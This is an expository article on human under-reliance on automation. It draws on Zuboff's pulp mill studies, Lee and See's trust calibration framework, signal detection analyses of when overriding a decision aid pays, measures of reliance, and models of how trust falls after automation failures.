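# Under-reliance on automation: when people override systems that would have performed better

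## What under-reliance on automation is

Under-reliance on automation is the failure to use an automated system when using it would have given a better expected result. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this disuse. Automation here means technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. The operator is the person who can accept, reject or switch off what the automation does, such as a pilot, plant controller, doctor or manager.

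An early case comes from paper-making. Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at the Harvard Business School, visited three pulp mills that had moved to computer control and described them in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators who had spent their working lives on the mill floor now sat in front of screens in a control room, and some of them rejected the automatic controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on why people do or do not rely on machines, use this refusal as their example of operators who trust automation too little and so undermine its benefits.

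Before the computers came, the operators judged the pulp directly. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* (Burton-Jones) gives feeling and smelling the pulp as examples of the knowledge that the new systems displaced. Papermakers at Frogmore Mill in England, which was not part of Zuboff's study, show how much of this knowledge a papermaker can have. For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, Krebs (2017) watched them run a small machine built in 1902. They constantly walked up and down it, reaching between the hot drying cylinders to feel how moist the paper was. They listened to the vacuum that draws water out of the pulp, because it gets louder when the pulp is too wet. At the end of the line they ran a palm over the turning reel, where a slight snag meant that a thin spot had begun to form. From each cue they could tell roughly where the trouble was and what to adjust.

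An operator has to work out what a number on a screen refers to. Zuboff's operators felt that they could no longer see or touch their work, which she describes as being "robbed of one's senses". *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, Merle Rubin's review of Zuboff's book in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes an interviewee who compared the change to "driving down the highway with your lights out". The operators had doubts about their own actions as well as the readings, because someone who presses a button in a control room cannot feel whether anything has happened in the mill. *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a review in Management Today, says they made do with closed-circuit television pictures of the floors they used to walk.

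Lee and See infer from Zuboff's account that the operators' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. The move to the control room had taken away the operators' old way of checking readings just when they had a lot of checking to do. Operators who had already worked with computers accepted the new systems more readily.

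The mills are weaker evidence that the refusals were mistakes. Rubin remarks that Zuboff was less interested in what the computers produced than in how it felt to work with them. Her interviews are good evidence that operators mistrusted the controllers, but a poor basis for estimating how much better the controllers would have run the mill. Rubin also reports the opposite failing in the same workforce, where some operators came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen.

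### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for over-reliance and under-reliance on automation date from 1997. That year Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Riley, a researcher at Honeywell, used four terms to classify how people deal with automation.

Use is a neutral term for operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, where operators depend on automation although their own judgement or control would have given a better expected result. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.

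Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse. For instance, they trace much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who did not consider how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. When an operator ignores such an alarm, the fault may lie with the designer.

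Switching automation off is part of ordinary use, so it is disuse only when the automation would have produced better results. Suppose two plant controllers, equally irritated with an automatic regulator, switch it off and run the process by hand. The first produces worse output than the regulator would have. The second produces better output, because a sensor had failed and the regulator was working from false readings. Only the first is a case of disuse, although both controllers had the same attitude and did the same thing. It is also disuse when an operator who admires the regulator forgets to turn it on.

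The comparison is between expected results, meaning averages over many similar cases. For example, if a decision aid (automation that gives advice and leaves the decision to the operator) is right about which pumps need repair in 90 cases out of 100, and an engineer working alone is right in 80, an engineer who always relies on their own judgement makes ten fewer correct decisions per hundred than the aid would. Rejecting the aid's advice is a corrective override when the aid is wrong and the engineer is right, and a harmful override when the aid is right. A habit of overriding can include many corrective overrides and still be disuse if the harmful ones do more harm than the corrective ones prevent.

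### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Lee and See warn against treating trust and reliance as the same thing, so a lack of trust in the controllers would not by itself explain what the paper mill operators did. They found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and even the resulting behaviour. To separate these meanings, they borrow a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, as far as circumstances allow.

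Lee and See's diagram of their model labels four stages, which are belief formation, trust evolution, intention formation and reliance action. Trust belongs to the second stage and reliance to the last. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help an individual achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. A mill operator might watch a controller hold the pulp steady for a week (belief), come to trust it (attitude), decide to leave it running through the night shift (intention), and then leave it running (reliance).

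Any step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The choice also depends on the operator's workload and on self-confidence, which is their belief in how well they would do the task without the automation. People can also rely on automation without trusting it, as when computerisation left some of Zuboff's mill workers, in Rubin's words, "dependent on a machine they didn't trust".

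Lee and See say only that people tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. Someone diagnosing a workplace therefore can't infer underuse from a survey in which operators report low trust, or distrust from a log full of overrides.

### Calibration

Lee and See judge whether trust is too low or too high by comparing it with what the automation can do, and they call the match between the two calibration. Their graph shows the automation's capability, from poor to excellent, on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust in it on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the area below it represents distrust, which may lead to disuse.

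Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes better automation from worse. An operator with poor resolution has much the same moderate trust in every system, which appears on the graph as a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal once. The operator overtrusts the weak systems to the left of the crossing and distrusts the strong ones to the right, so it would be a mistake to class such a person as trusting or sceptical by temperament.

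Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver whose lane-keeping system fails on worn road markings has good reason to distrust it in those conditions. If the driver then turns off the automatic emergency brake as well, the distrust has spread to a function that has little to do with lane keeping.

Useful as the graph is, it leaves out the operator's own ability, and disuse depends on that too. Say a fault detector is right 70 per cent of the time and a technician believes that the figure is 60. On the graph this is distrust. What it costs depends on how well the technician would do alone:

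| Technician's accuracy alone (correctly known) | What the technician chooses, believing the detector is 60% accurate | Better choice, given that it is 70% accurate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Follow the detector | Follow the detector | No loss |
| 65% | Go by own judgement | Follow the detector | Disuse |
| 90% | Go by own judgement | Go by own judgement | No loss |

The error in trust is the same in all three rows, but it leads to a wrong choice only in the middle one, where the technician's own accuracy falls between the detector's actual accuracy and the technician's estimate of it. A technician with perfectly calibrated trust in the detector could make the same wrong choice by overrating their own skill. Correcting an operator's trust is therefore useful mainly where the operator and the automation are close in ability, or where the misjudgement is large.

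### Switching off, ignoring and rejecting

People refuse automation in three main ways, according to what the automation does.

When automation controls something, people can under-rely on it by switching it off. For example, a driver on a motorway turns off the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and uses the pedals instead. The operators who rejected the controllers in Zuboff's mills are another example. The person then does the whole task, and any loss builds up until they turn the automation back on.

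An alarm does not act on the process it monitors, so people disregard it simply by carrying on as before. Someone making toast, for example, may hear the smoke alarm and keep buttering. Researchers call acting on an alarm when it sounds compliance, and they distinguish it from trusting that silence means nothing is wrong. A person who ignores every beep in the kitchen may still sleep soundly, assuming the alarm would wake them in a real fire. The same person may eventually go from ignoring the alarm to disconnecting it by taking out the battery.

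With a decision aid, the operator sees the advice but follows their own opinion instead. A commuter sees the satellite navigation recommend a detour, takes the usual road and sits in traffic. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a bank that installed a system that could make many of its credit analysts' routine calculations. The bank's technologists thought they were freeing the analysts from the most mechanical part of the job, but six months later none of the twenty analysts had used it. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one of them asked. This analyst objected to handing over the work, an objection that would apply even if the system never made an error. A data analyst at a large bank instead doubted that the computer was performing the proper calculations on her numbers, and she reworked most of them by hand, although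 a report then took almost twice as long.

Lee and See point out that automation often has many modes and that reliance is frequently a matter of degree. For example, a driver can leave the cruise control on while keeping a foot over the brake. Lee and See treat reliance as a choice between on and off only to keep the discussion manageable.

### Two literatures on one behaviour

Engineers approached the subject by studying control-room operators. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. By the early 1990s, researchers were testing this idea in simulated plants, where volunteers could run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They were interested in operators who work with one system for hours and learn how it behaves, and they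 called under-reliance "disuse".

Psychologists came to the subject through research on prediction. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did as well or better. Professionals still preferred their own judgement, and later psychologists wanted to know why. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Researchers have since studied the same question with advice from artificial intelligence, usually calling the behaviour under-reliance.

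Zuboff's bank analysts would fit the research on either algorithm aversion or disuse, though neither term was in use in 1981. The terms are not quite interchangeable. "Aversion" suggests a motive, but "disuse" does not, so it would also cover an operator who was merely too busy to use the system. Algorithm aversion also includes preferring another person's forecast to the machine's, whereas the disuse literature nearly always compares the machine with the operator's own control. The settings differ too. A volunteer who makes a series of forecasts for a small bonus is in a different position from an operator who must answer for a spoiled batch of pulp, so a finding from one setting needs checking before anyone applies it in the other.

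When someone suspects that operators override a system too often, the first step is to test whether the overrides are mistakes, because a campaign against overriding will otherwise suppress overrides that correct the system's errors along with the harmful ones. The second is to find the cause, since evidence of the system's accuracy will do little for an operator who already believes in it but has no time to switch it on. The third is to estimate the loss, because some disuse costs less than the retraining or redesign that would fix it. Only then is it sensible to try to correct the behaviour, without teaching operators to follow the system when it is wrong.

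## How to tell whether an override was a mistake

To judge an override, one has to know whether the advice was right as well as what the operator did with it. In a task with two possible answers, this gives four outcomes. Suppose an inspector has to decide which of 1,000 welds are cracked. Half of them are. A decision aid gives the right answer for 90 per cent of the welds, whether cracked or sound, and the inspector working alone is right about 75 per cent. Their errors are independent, so a weld that the aid misjudges is no harder than usual for the inspector. If the inspector ignores the aid altogether, the results are:

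| | Aid right (900 welds) | Aid wrong (100 welds) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's decision matches the advice | Right advice followed: 675 | Wrong advice followed: 25 |
| Inspector's decision goes against the advice | Harmful override: 225 | Corrective override: 75 |

The inspector follows right advice 75 per cent of the time (675 out of 900) and overrides wrong advice 75 per cent of the time (75 out of 100). Neither rate means much alone, because an inspector can score 100 per cent on one and zero on the other by always following the aid or always contradicting it. This aid gives right advice nine times as often as wrong advice, so a drop of one percentage point in the first rate means nine more welds judged wrongly, and the second rate must rise nine points to make up for them.

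### When an override pays

The inspector and the aid disagree about 300 of the welds, and the aid is right about 225 of these, or 75 per cent. That is lower than its usual 90 per cent because the inspector's disagreement is some evidence that the aid is wrong. Always following the aid gives 90 per cent correct decisions. Overriding it at every disagreement gives 75 per cent, the inspector's own score, and overriding it at half of the disagreements, chosen at random, gives 82.5 per cent. When both kinds of error are equally serious, a set of overrides improves the results only if more than half of them are corrective, and here only a quarter are.

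The inspector can do better than the aid only by picking out the disagreements in which the aid is probably wrong. Before anyone looks at a particular weld, the odds are 9 to 1 that the aid's answer is right. The judgement of an inspector who is right three times out of four is, on average, evidence of 3 to 1 for the inspector's answer. When the two disagree, this reduces the odds that the aid is right from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is the 75 per cent again. An override is therefore justified only when what the inspector sees in this weld favours the inspector's answer by more than 9 to 1. A visible gap that almost never occurs in a sound weld is enough to reject the answer "sound", but a faint shadow that is twice as common in cracked welds as in sound ones is not.

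These figures depend on the inspector's errors being independent of the aid's, which they may not be if both work from the same poor radiographs. If the inspector misjudges every weld that the aid misjudges, they disagree about only 150 welds, and the aid is right about all of them. If they never misjudge the same weld, they disagree about 350, and the aid is right about 71 per cent. Anyone with records of both sets of judgements should count the disagreements instead of assuming independence.

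### The best an operator and an aid can do together

Signal detection theory, the standard model of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, can be used to work out how often the inspector will have evidence that strong. The theory treats the evidence in each case as a number, such as how crack-like a weld looks. Cracked welds tend to have higher numbers than sound ones, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 is guessing. An inspector who doesn't lean towards either answer will be right 75 per cent of the time with a d′ of about 1.35, and 90 per cent of the time with a d′ of about 2.56.

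The most favourable case is an aid that shows how strong its evidence is. The best strategy is then to average the two sets of evidence, weighting each by the sensitivity of its source. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use the result as the upper limit on what a team can achieve:

d′(team) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²)

For the inspector and the aid this comes to about 2.9, or 92.6 per cent correct.

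An aid that answers only "cracked" or "sound" gives the inspector less information, so the limit is lower. The inspector should then call a weld cracked on slight evidence if the aid's answer is "cracked", and only on strong evidence if it is "sound". The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, give a best possible result of 90.7 per cent for this pair. The table compares this with the results of cruder ways of settling disagreements.

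| What the inspector does at a disagreement | Harmful overrides | Corrective overrides | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always overrides | 225 | 75 | 750 |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 113 | 38 | 825 |
| Overrides one time in ten, at random | 23 | 8 | 885 |
| Overrides only when the evidence beats 9 to 1 | 10 | 17 | 907 |

The inspectors in the table's bottom two rows override about equally often, on roughly 30 welds in 1,000, but one does worse than the aid and the other does better, so an override count would not distinguish them. The inspector can add little to the aid, since even perfect judgement about when to override gains only seven welds over always following it, while indiscriminate overriding can lose 150. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* recommends teaming people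 with decision aids only when their abilities complement each other, and warns that people given an aid will try to contribute to the task anyway.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how close people come to the limit. Their 113 participants judged whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and, after each image, whether their own answer had been correct. Participants scored about 84 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the aid, so the advice helped them, but they would have done better by copying it. Displaying the strength of the aid's evidence made no detectable difference, and participants who earned points for correct answers fell short by a similar amount.

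Of the strategies that Bartlett and McCarley used for comparison, probability matching came closest to the participants' sensitivity. Someone who matches probabilities defers to a 93-per-cent-accurate aid on 93 per cent of occasions and uses their own judgement on the rest, much like the inspector in the fourth row of the table. The participants' answers did not fit this strategy in detail, so it is a guide to how well people perform with an aid rather than to how they decide. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people combined theirs with an aid's.

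Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. With the least accurate aid, participants performed close to the best possible level, because ignoring it made little difference. With the more accurate aids they made better decisions, but fell much further short of the best possible level.

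Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Every group fell short of the optimum. The shortfall was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, when people had most reason to rely on the advice, and it reduced accuracy substantially. The researchers conclude that people do not increase their dependence enough when the aid gets better or their own task gets harder. This was a laboratory study whose participants had no long experience with the aid, but it suggests that an organisation should look for under-reliance after upgrading a system, even if its operators have become more accurate.

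### Following more is not discriminating better

Operators who override too much can improve by following the aid more often, or by getting better at telling good advice from bad. Both changes raise accuracy, and they are easy to confuse.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, with photographs, technical details and a verdict from an AI system. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about 75 per cent of them, as judged by three automotive experts.

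Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials. Harmful overrides occurred in 20.8 per cent of trials and corrective ones in 9.7 per cent. Because the AI was right three times out of four, overriding at random would have produced three harmful overrides for every corrective one. The actual ratio was about two to one, so people had some ability to spot bad advice, but not nearly enough to make overriding worthwhile. They made between 61.8 and 66.9 per cent of decisions correctly, depending on what the screen displayed, whereas they would have got 75 per cent right by agreeing with the AI every time.

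The plainest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. The fullest also showed one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, with a written explanation for every verdict. People followed 77.4 per cent of correct advice with the fullest display and 67.8 per cent with the plainest. However, they overrode only 35.4 per cent of wrong advice with the fullest display, compared with 43.8 per cent with the plainest.

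They followed right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, nearly as if they had just become more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points because there was three times as much right advice as wrong. Had the AI been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about half a point. People who were better at telling right advice from wrong would have followed more of the right advice without also following more of the wrong.

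Signal detection theory can separate how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, measured by d′, from their bias towards agreeing, measured by c, where lower values mean a stronger bias. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, both studies of people choosing between an aid's recommended plan and an alternative, report their results this way. Applying the method to the pooled results for used cars gives a d′ of 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the fullest, while c moves from −0.31 to −0.56. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong with either display, and the fullest display mostly increased their readiness to agree.

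Much of the change came from listings on which the photograph-based and detail-based verdicts agreed. Showing people this agreement led them to follow 80.0 per cent of the right advice, up from 70.8, and to override 25.0 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 37.5. Showing the verdicts had no effect when they conflicted. Yet the agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had kept the AI equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same AI model, so they were not independent.

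The study provides less evidence about how often participants caught errors than about how often they followed good advice, because only a quarter of the trials involved wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in corrective overriding across all four displays, but they did find one between displays with and without the separate verdicts. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn from it which cues to rely on.

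Agreeing more often with a good aid helps when the operator is less accurate than the aid. But a rise in accuracy after a redesign does not necessarily mean that operators have become better at catching the aid's errors. If the aid later deteriorates, their accuracy may fall with it.

### Measures of reliance

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with AI advice. Eight reported the agreement rate, which is how often the final decision matches the advice. Eight reported switching, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. The agreement rate can also overstate reliance. The inspector who overrides half of all disagreements at random has an agreement rate of 85 per cent, mostly because of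 the 700 welds on which the inspector and the system would have agreed anyway.

Conditional error rates are more informative. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, psychologists who tested aids for spotting camouflaged soldiers, compared how often people erred when the aid was right, a sign of disuse, with how often they erred when it was wrong, a sign of misuse. With two possible answers, each error rate is 100 per cent minus one of the two rates from the start of this section. The half-random inspector errs on 12.5 per cent of the welds that the aid gets right and 62.5 per cent of those it gets wrong. The 12.5 per cent understates the disuse because it is a share of all the welds that the aid gets right, including those that the inspector would have judged correctly without help.

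In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that leave out such cases. People first answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. Among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the first answer. The half-random inspector scores 50 per cent on both. Anyone who overrides at random, however often, gets scores that add up to 100 per cent, so a higher total suggests that the person can tell right advice from wrong. The best possible inspector in the table scores 96 and 23 per cent.

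When relative AI reliance rises and relative self-reliance falls, people may just be following the AI more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they listed only the features that had influenced the AI. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both effects are very uncertain in size, with estimates from about 1 per cent or less to 25 per cent or more.

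Schemmer's measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments collected one. Workplace logs usually don't include this record, and asking operators for it may change how they treat the advice. The experiments also aren't much like workplaces, since 20 of the 22 used novices.

The cases a rate is based on also matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave their own answer and then saw the answers of two AI agents. Teams that were wrong missed the AI's help in 3.9 per cent of cases, and teams that were right were misled by an AI in 1.7 per cent. By this account, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but both were rare.

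Teams were unsure of their own answer in 820 of the 998 cases where help was available, and they missed the help in only 1.1 per cent of those 820. In the other 178 cases they were confident, and they missed it 16.9 per cent of the time. A team with no firm answer has little reason to override anything, so the higher figure is the better starting point for studying overrides. The misses were also concentrated in cases where one agent had repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had given the right one. Teams missed the help in 64.5 per cent of 31 such cases.

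Even so, the trivia players used advice much better than the car buyers did. Their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for their first answers and 59.4 per cent for an AI agent picked at random. The players were experts in the subject, and Gor and colleagues had the questions written so that people and AI would have different strengths.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because operators don't know which it is when they decide. The best possible inspector still makes 93 errors, 83 of them by following wrong advice. Judged by outcomes, those 83 would count as over-reliance, even though no other use of the same evidence would do better.

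Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. They measure the loss relative to an ideal decision-maker with the same information and divide it into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too much or too little overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. In the example of the half-random inspector, the ideal is 907 correct decisions. Someone who had to override half of the disagreements, but chose the most promising ones, would make 858. The inspector makes 825, so overriding too often loses 49 correct decisions and choosing the wrong disagreements loses another 33. Overriding less often would recover much of the first loss, but reducing the second requires better information about when the aid fails.

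### Good overrides that look bad

So far both kinds of error have cost the same. Suppose instead that missing a crack costs twenty times as much as repairing a sound weld. One in ten welds that the aid classifies as sound is cracked. Repairing all ten wastes nine repairs, while missing the crack costs as much as twenty. The right decision is therefore to override the aid and repair the weld, unless the inspector has good evidence that it is sound. Yet nine in ten of these overrides will be classed as harmful if one counts only right and wrong answers. These proportions also depend on how common cracks are, which matters a great deal for alarms designed to detect rare events.

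Operators may also have information that the aid lacks. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 comparison of clinicians with formulas started the research on algorithm aversion, gave what became the standard example. A formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be foolish to stick to the formula, even though it is usually right.

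If an aid gives odds of 9 to 1 that a man will go to the cinema, learning that he has a broken leg easily outweighs them. Anyone can check the injury, and its effect on the trip is hardly in doubt. Most reasons for overriding are weaker than that, and an operator who claims to find one as strong in every third case is probably mistaken about many of them. But a reviewer who sees only the data that went into the aid can't tell whether an override was based on such a fact or on a hunch, so operators have to record their reasons when they override, before anyone knows the outcome.

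Sometimes the outcome never becomes known. If a doctor rejects a program's recommendation to test a patient for heart disease, there is no test result to show who was right. A reviewer could look at similar patients who were tested, but the doctor may have skipped the test because of something in the consultation that was not recorded. The untested patients may then be healthier than tested patients with similar records, and the comparison will make the doctor's overrides seem worse than they were. Studies of overrides in medicine, courts and business all face this problem.

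Even when outcomes are known, a single one is weak evidence of an inspector's judgment. Of the best possible inspector's 27 overrides, 10 are harmful. Reviewing only those 10 would make the inspector's judgment look worse than it is, and reviewing only the other 17 would make it look better. A run of cases is better evidence. In 20 overrides, the best possible inspector would be right about 13 times on average, while one who overrides at random would be right about 5 times.

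## Why trust falls after a failure and may not return

Some operators use a system readily until they see it fail, then keep refusing it even after it has been repaired. In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray of the University of Illinois studied how trust changes after a failure.

### The pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant. Its operators set a juice pump, a steam pump and a heater, and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. The plant responded with a delay, as real plants do, so the effects of a bad setting took time to appear.

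In some trials the researchers introduced a fault, so that the plant did not deliver what the operator had set. Some faults were transient, and others continued from trial to trial. The average error ranged from 15 to 35 per cent, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapts the results for pilots. At 35 per cent, a pump set to 100 units would deliver around 65 or 135.

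The operators rated their trust from 1 to 10, and Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. With its constants multiplied out, it reads:

trust now = 0.57 × trust last trial − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance last trial

Faults are coded from 1 (15 per cent) to 4 (35 per cent), and performance is a percentage of the best possible. By this equation, one trial with a 35 per cent fault immediately lowers trust by about 3 points, even if performance does not suffer. After the fault has gone, trust is still down by 0.5 points in the next trial, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also reports that the effects of both kinds of fault were spread over several trials.

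If the same fault continues, the equation predicts a trust loss of about 4 points. In practice, trust began to recover while a continuous fault was still present. Lee and See attribute this to operators coming to understand the fault and learning to work around it. The equation can account for this recovery through improved performance, as a lasting gain of 10 percentage points eventually adds about 1.1 points of trust.

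However, Jieun Lee (2020) notes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that trust did not return to its earlier level after the faults. The equation can't explain this, because it assumes that the effect of a past fault fades to nothing once performance is back to normal. Lee and See suggest that operators who had taken manual control could no longer see how well the controller worked.

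A fault in one controller reduced operators' trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray published two related experiments in 1996, also with a simulated process plant. They found that operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, but rejected the automation they distrusted and did the work by hand. Muir and Moray concluded that an operator's trust is based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability.

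Jieun Lee repeated the study with 12 male students and a reprogrammed plant but did not find this order. Dependability best predicted the students' trust throughout. Lee and colleagues published a replication in 2021, which FORRT's online atlas of replications lists as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. Long, Lee and colleagues called for further attempts at replication in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022).

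The failed replication concerns what trust is based on at each stage and does not overturn the finding that failures reduce trust. But Jieun Lee's experiments make the effect look milder. Failures had a fairly small effect on trust in the simulated plants, and trust recovered when the machine then ran without errors. Lee also cites studies of automated driving in which trust recovered fully. In one, drivers' trust dipped just after the car asked them to take over, then resumed rising as the car drove without further errors. Those drivers kept using the automation, so they could see it working.

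### Why a repaired controller can stay off

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. People rarely use automation they distrust, so they may learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. Small initial differences in trust can therefore become large. Two operators may have nearly the same opinion of a new controller, but one tries it and finds that it works, while the other never turns it on. Early failures are especially harmful. Lee and See cite evidence that people who first use a system when it is unreliable still trust and use it less after it improves.

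How easily trust recovers depends on what operators can see of the automation's performance while they aren't relying on it. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can always observe from automation that they can observe only when it is engaged. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar performs even when they don't accept the information it provides, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. Automation that carries out actions is usually like the sorter, while automation that gathers information is usually like the radar.

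Gao and Lee built this difference into a mathematical model of an operator who chooses, trial after trial, between automatic and manual control. The operator's belief about how capable the automation is changes in one of two ways:

- **If the operator can observe the automation:** belief(n) = belief(n − 1) + [capability(n − 1) − belief(n − 1)] / b₁
- **If not:** belief(n) = belief(n − 1) + [initial belief − belief(n − 1)] / b₀

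Here n is the number of the trial. The constant b₁ is 1 when the display conveys the automation's capability perfectly, and higher when the display is less clear. The constant b₀ sets how slowly an operator who can't see the automation drifts back to their original opinion of it. Trust then follows belief:

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n − 1) + s × belief(n) + random variation

The constant s lies between 0 and 1, and trust changes slowly when s is low. The operator switches the automation off when trust is below self-confidence by more than a set margin, and back on when trust is above self-confidence by more than that margin.

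Suppose a controller has a capability of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its operator's trust in it is also 0.9. The operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6, which is an accurate estimate. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and the margin at 0.27. This example leaves out random variation and delay to keep the arithmetic simple, so belief equals the controller's present capability whenever the operator can observe it. A fault reduces the capability to 0.2 for three trials before an engineer repairs it.

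| Trial | Capability | Trust, if always observable | Trust minus self-confidence | Controller | Trust, if observable only when on | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.900 | +0.300 | On | 0.900 | On |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | −0.050 | On | 0.550 | On |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.225 | On | 0.375 | On |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.288 | −0.313 | Switched off | 0.288 | Switched off |
| 4 (repaired) | 0.9 | 0.594 | −0.006 | Off | 0.244 | Off |
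| 5 | 0.9 | 0.747 | +0.147 | Off | 0.222 | Off |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.823 | +0.223 | Off | 0.211 | Off |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.862 | +0.262 | Off | 0.205 | Off |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.881 | +0.281 | Switched on | 0.203 | Off |

In both cases the operator keeps the faulty controller on for two trials in which manual control would have been better, and switches it off in the third. An operator who can watch the repaired controller turns it back on in the fifth trial after the repair. The four trials before that count as disuse, because the operator runs the plant at 0.6 when the controller would have run it at 0.9.

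If an operator can't see the controller while it is off and keeps their last belief about it, they never turn it on again. Their trust falls towards that belief, 0.2, even though the controller now works perfectly well.

The result depends on the operator keeping the last belief. If b₀ is 1, the operator immediately returns to the original opinion of 0.9 and turns the controller on in trial 8, whether or not anyone has repaired it. With a b₀ of about 50, which Gao and Lee used for their own data, the operator in the example would wait more than 150 trials before turning the controller back on. Real operators can also break the loop by experimenting. Lee and See mention people who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

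The margin can cause disuse even when the operator can observe the controller. Suppose the repair restores the controller's capability only to 0.85. Trust can then exceed self-confidence by at most 0.25, which is less than the margin, so the operator leaves the controller off even though it is still much better than manual control. If the same controller had been on from the start, the operator would have had no reason to switch it off. Whether the operator uses a controller of a given quality therefore depends on whether it is already running.

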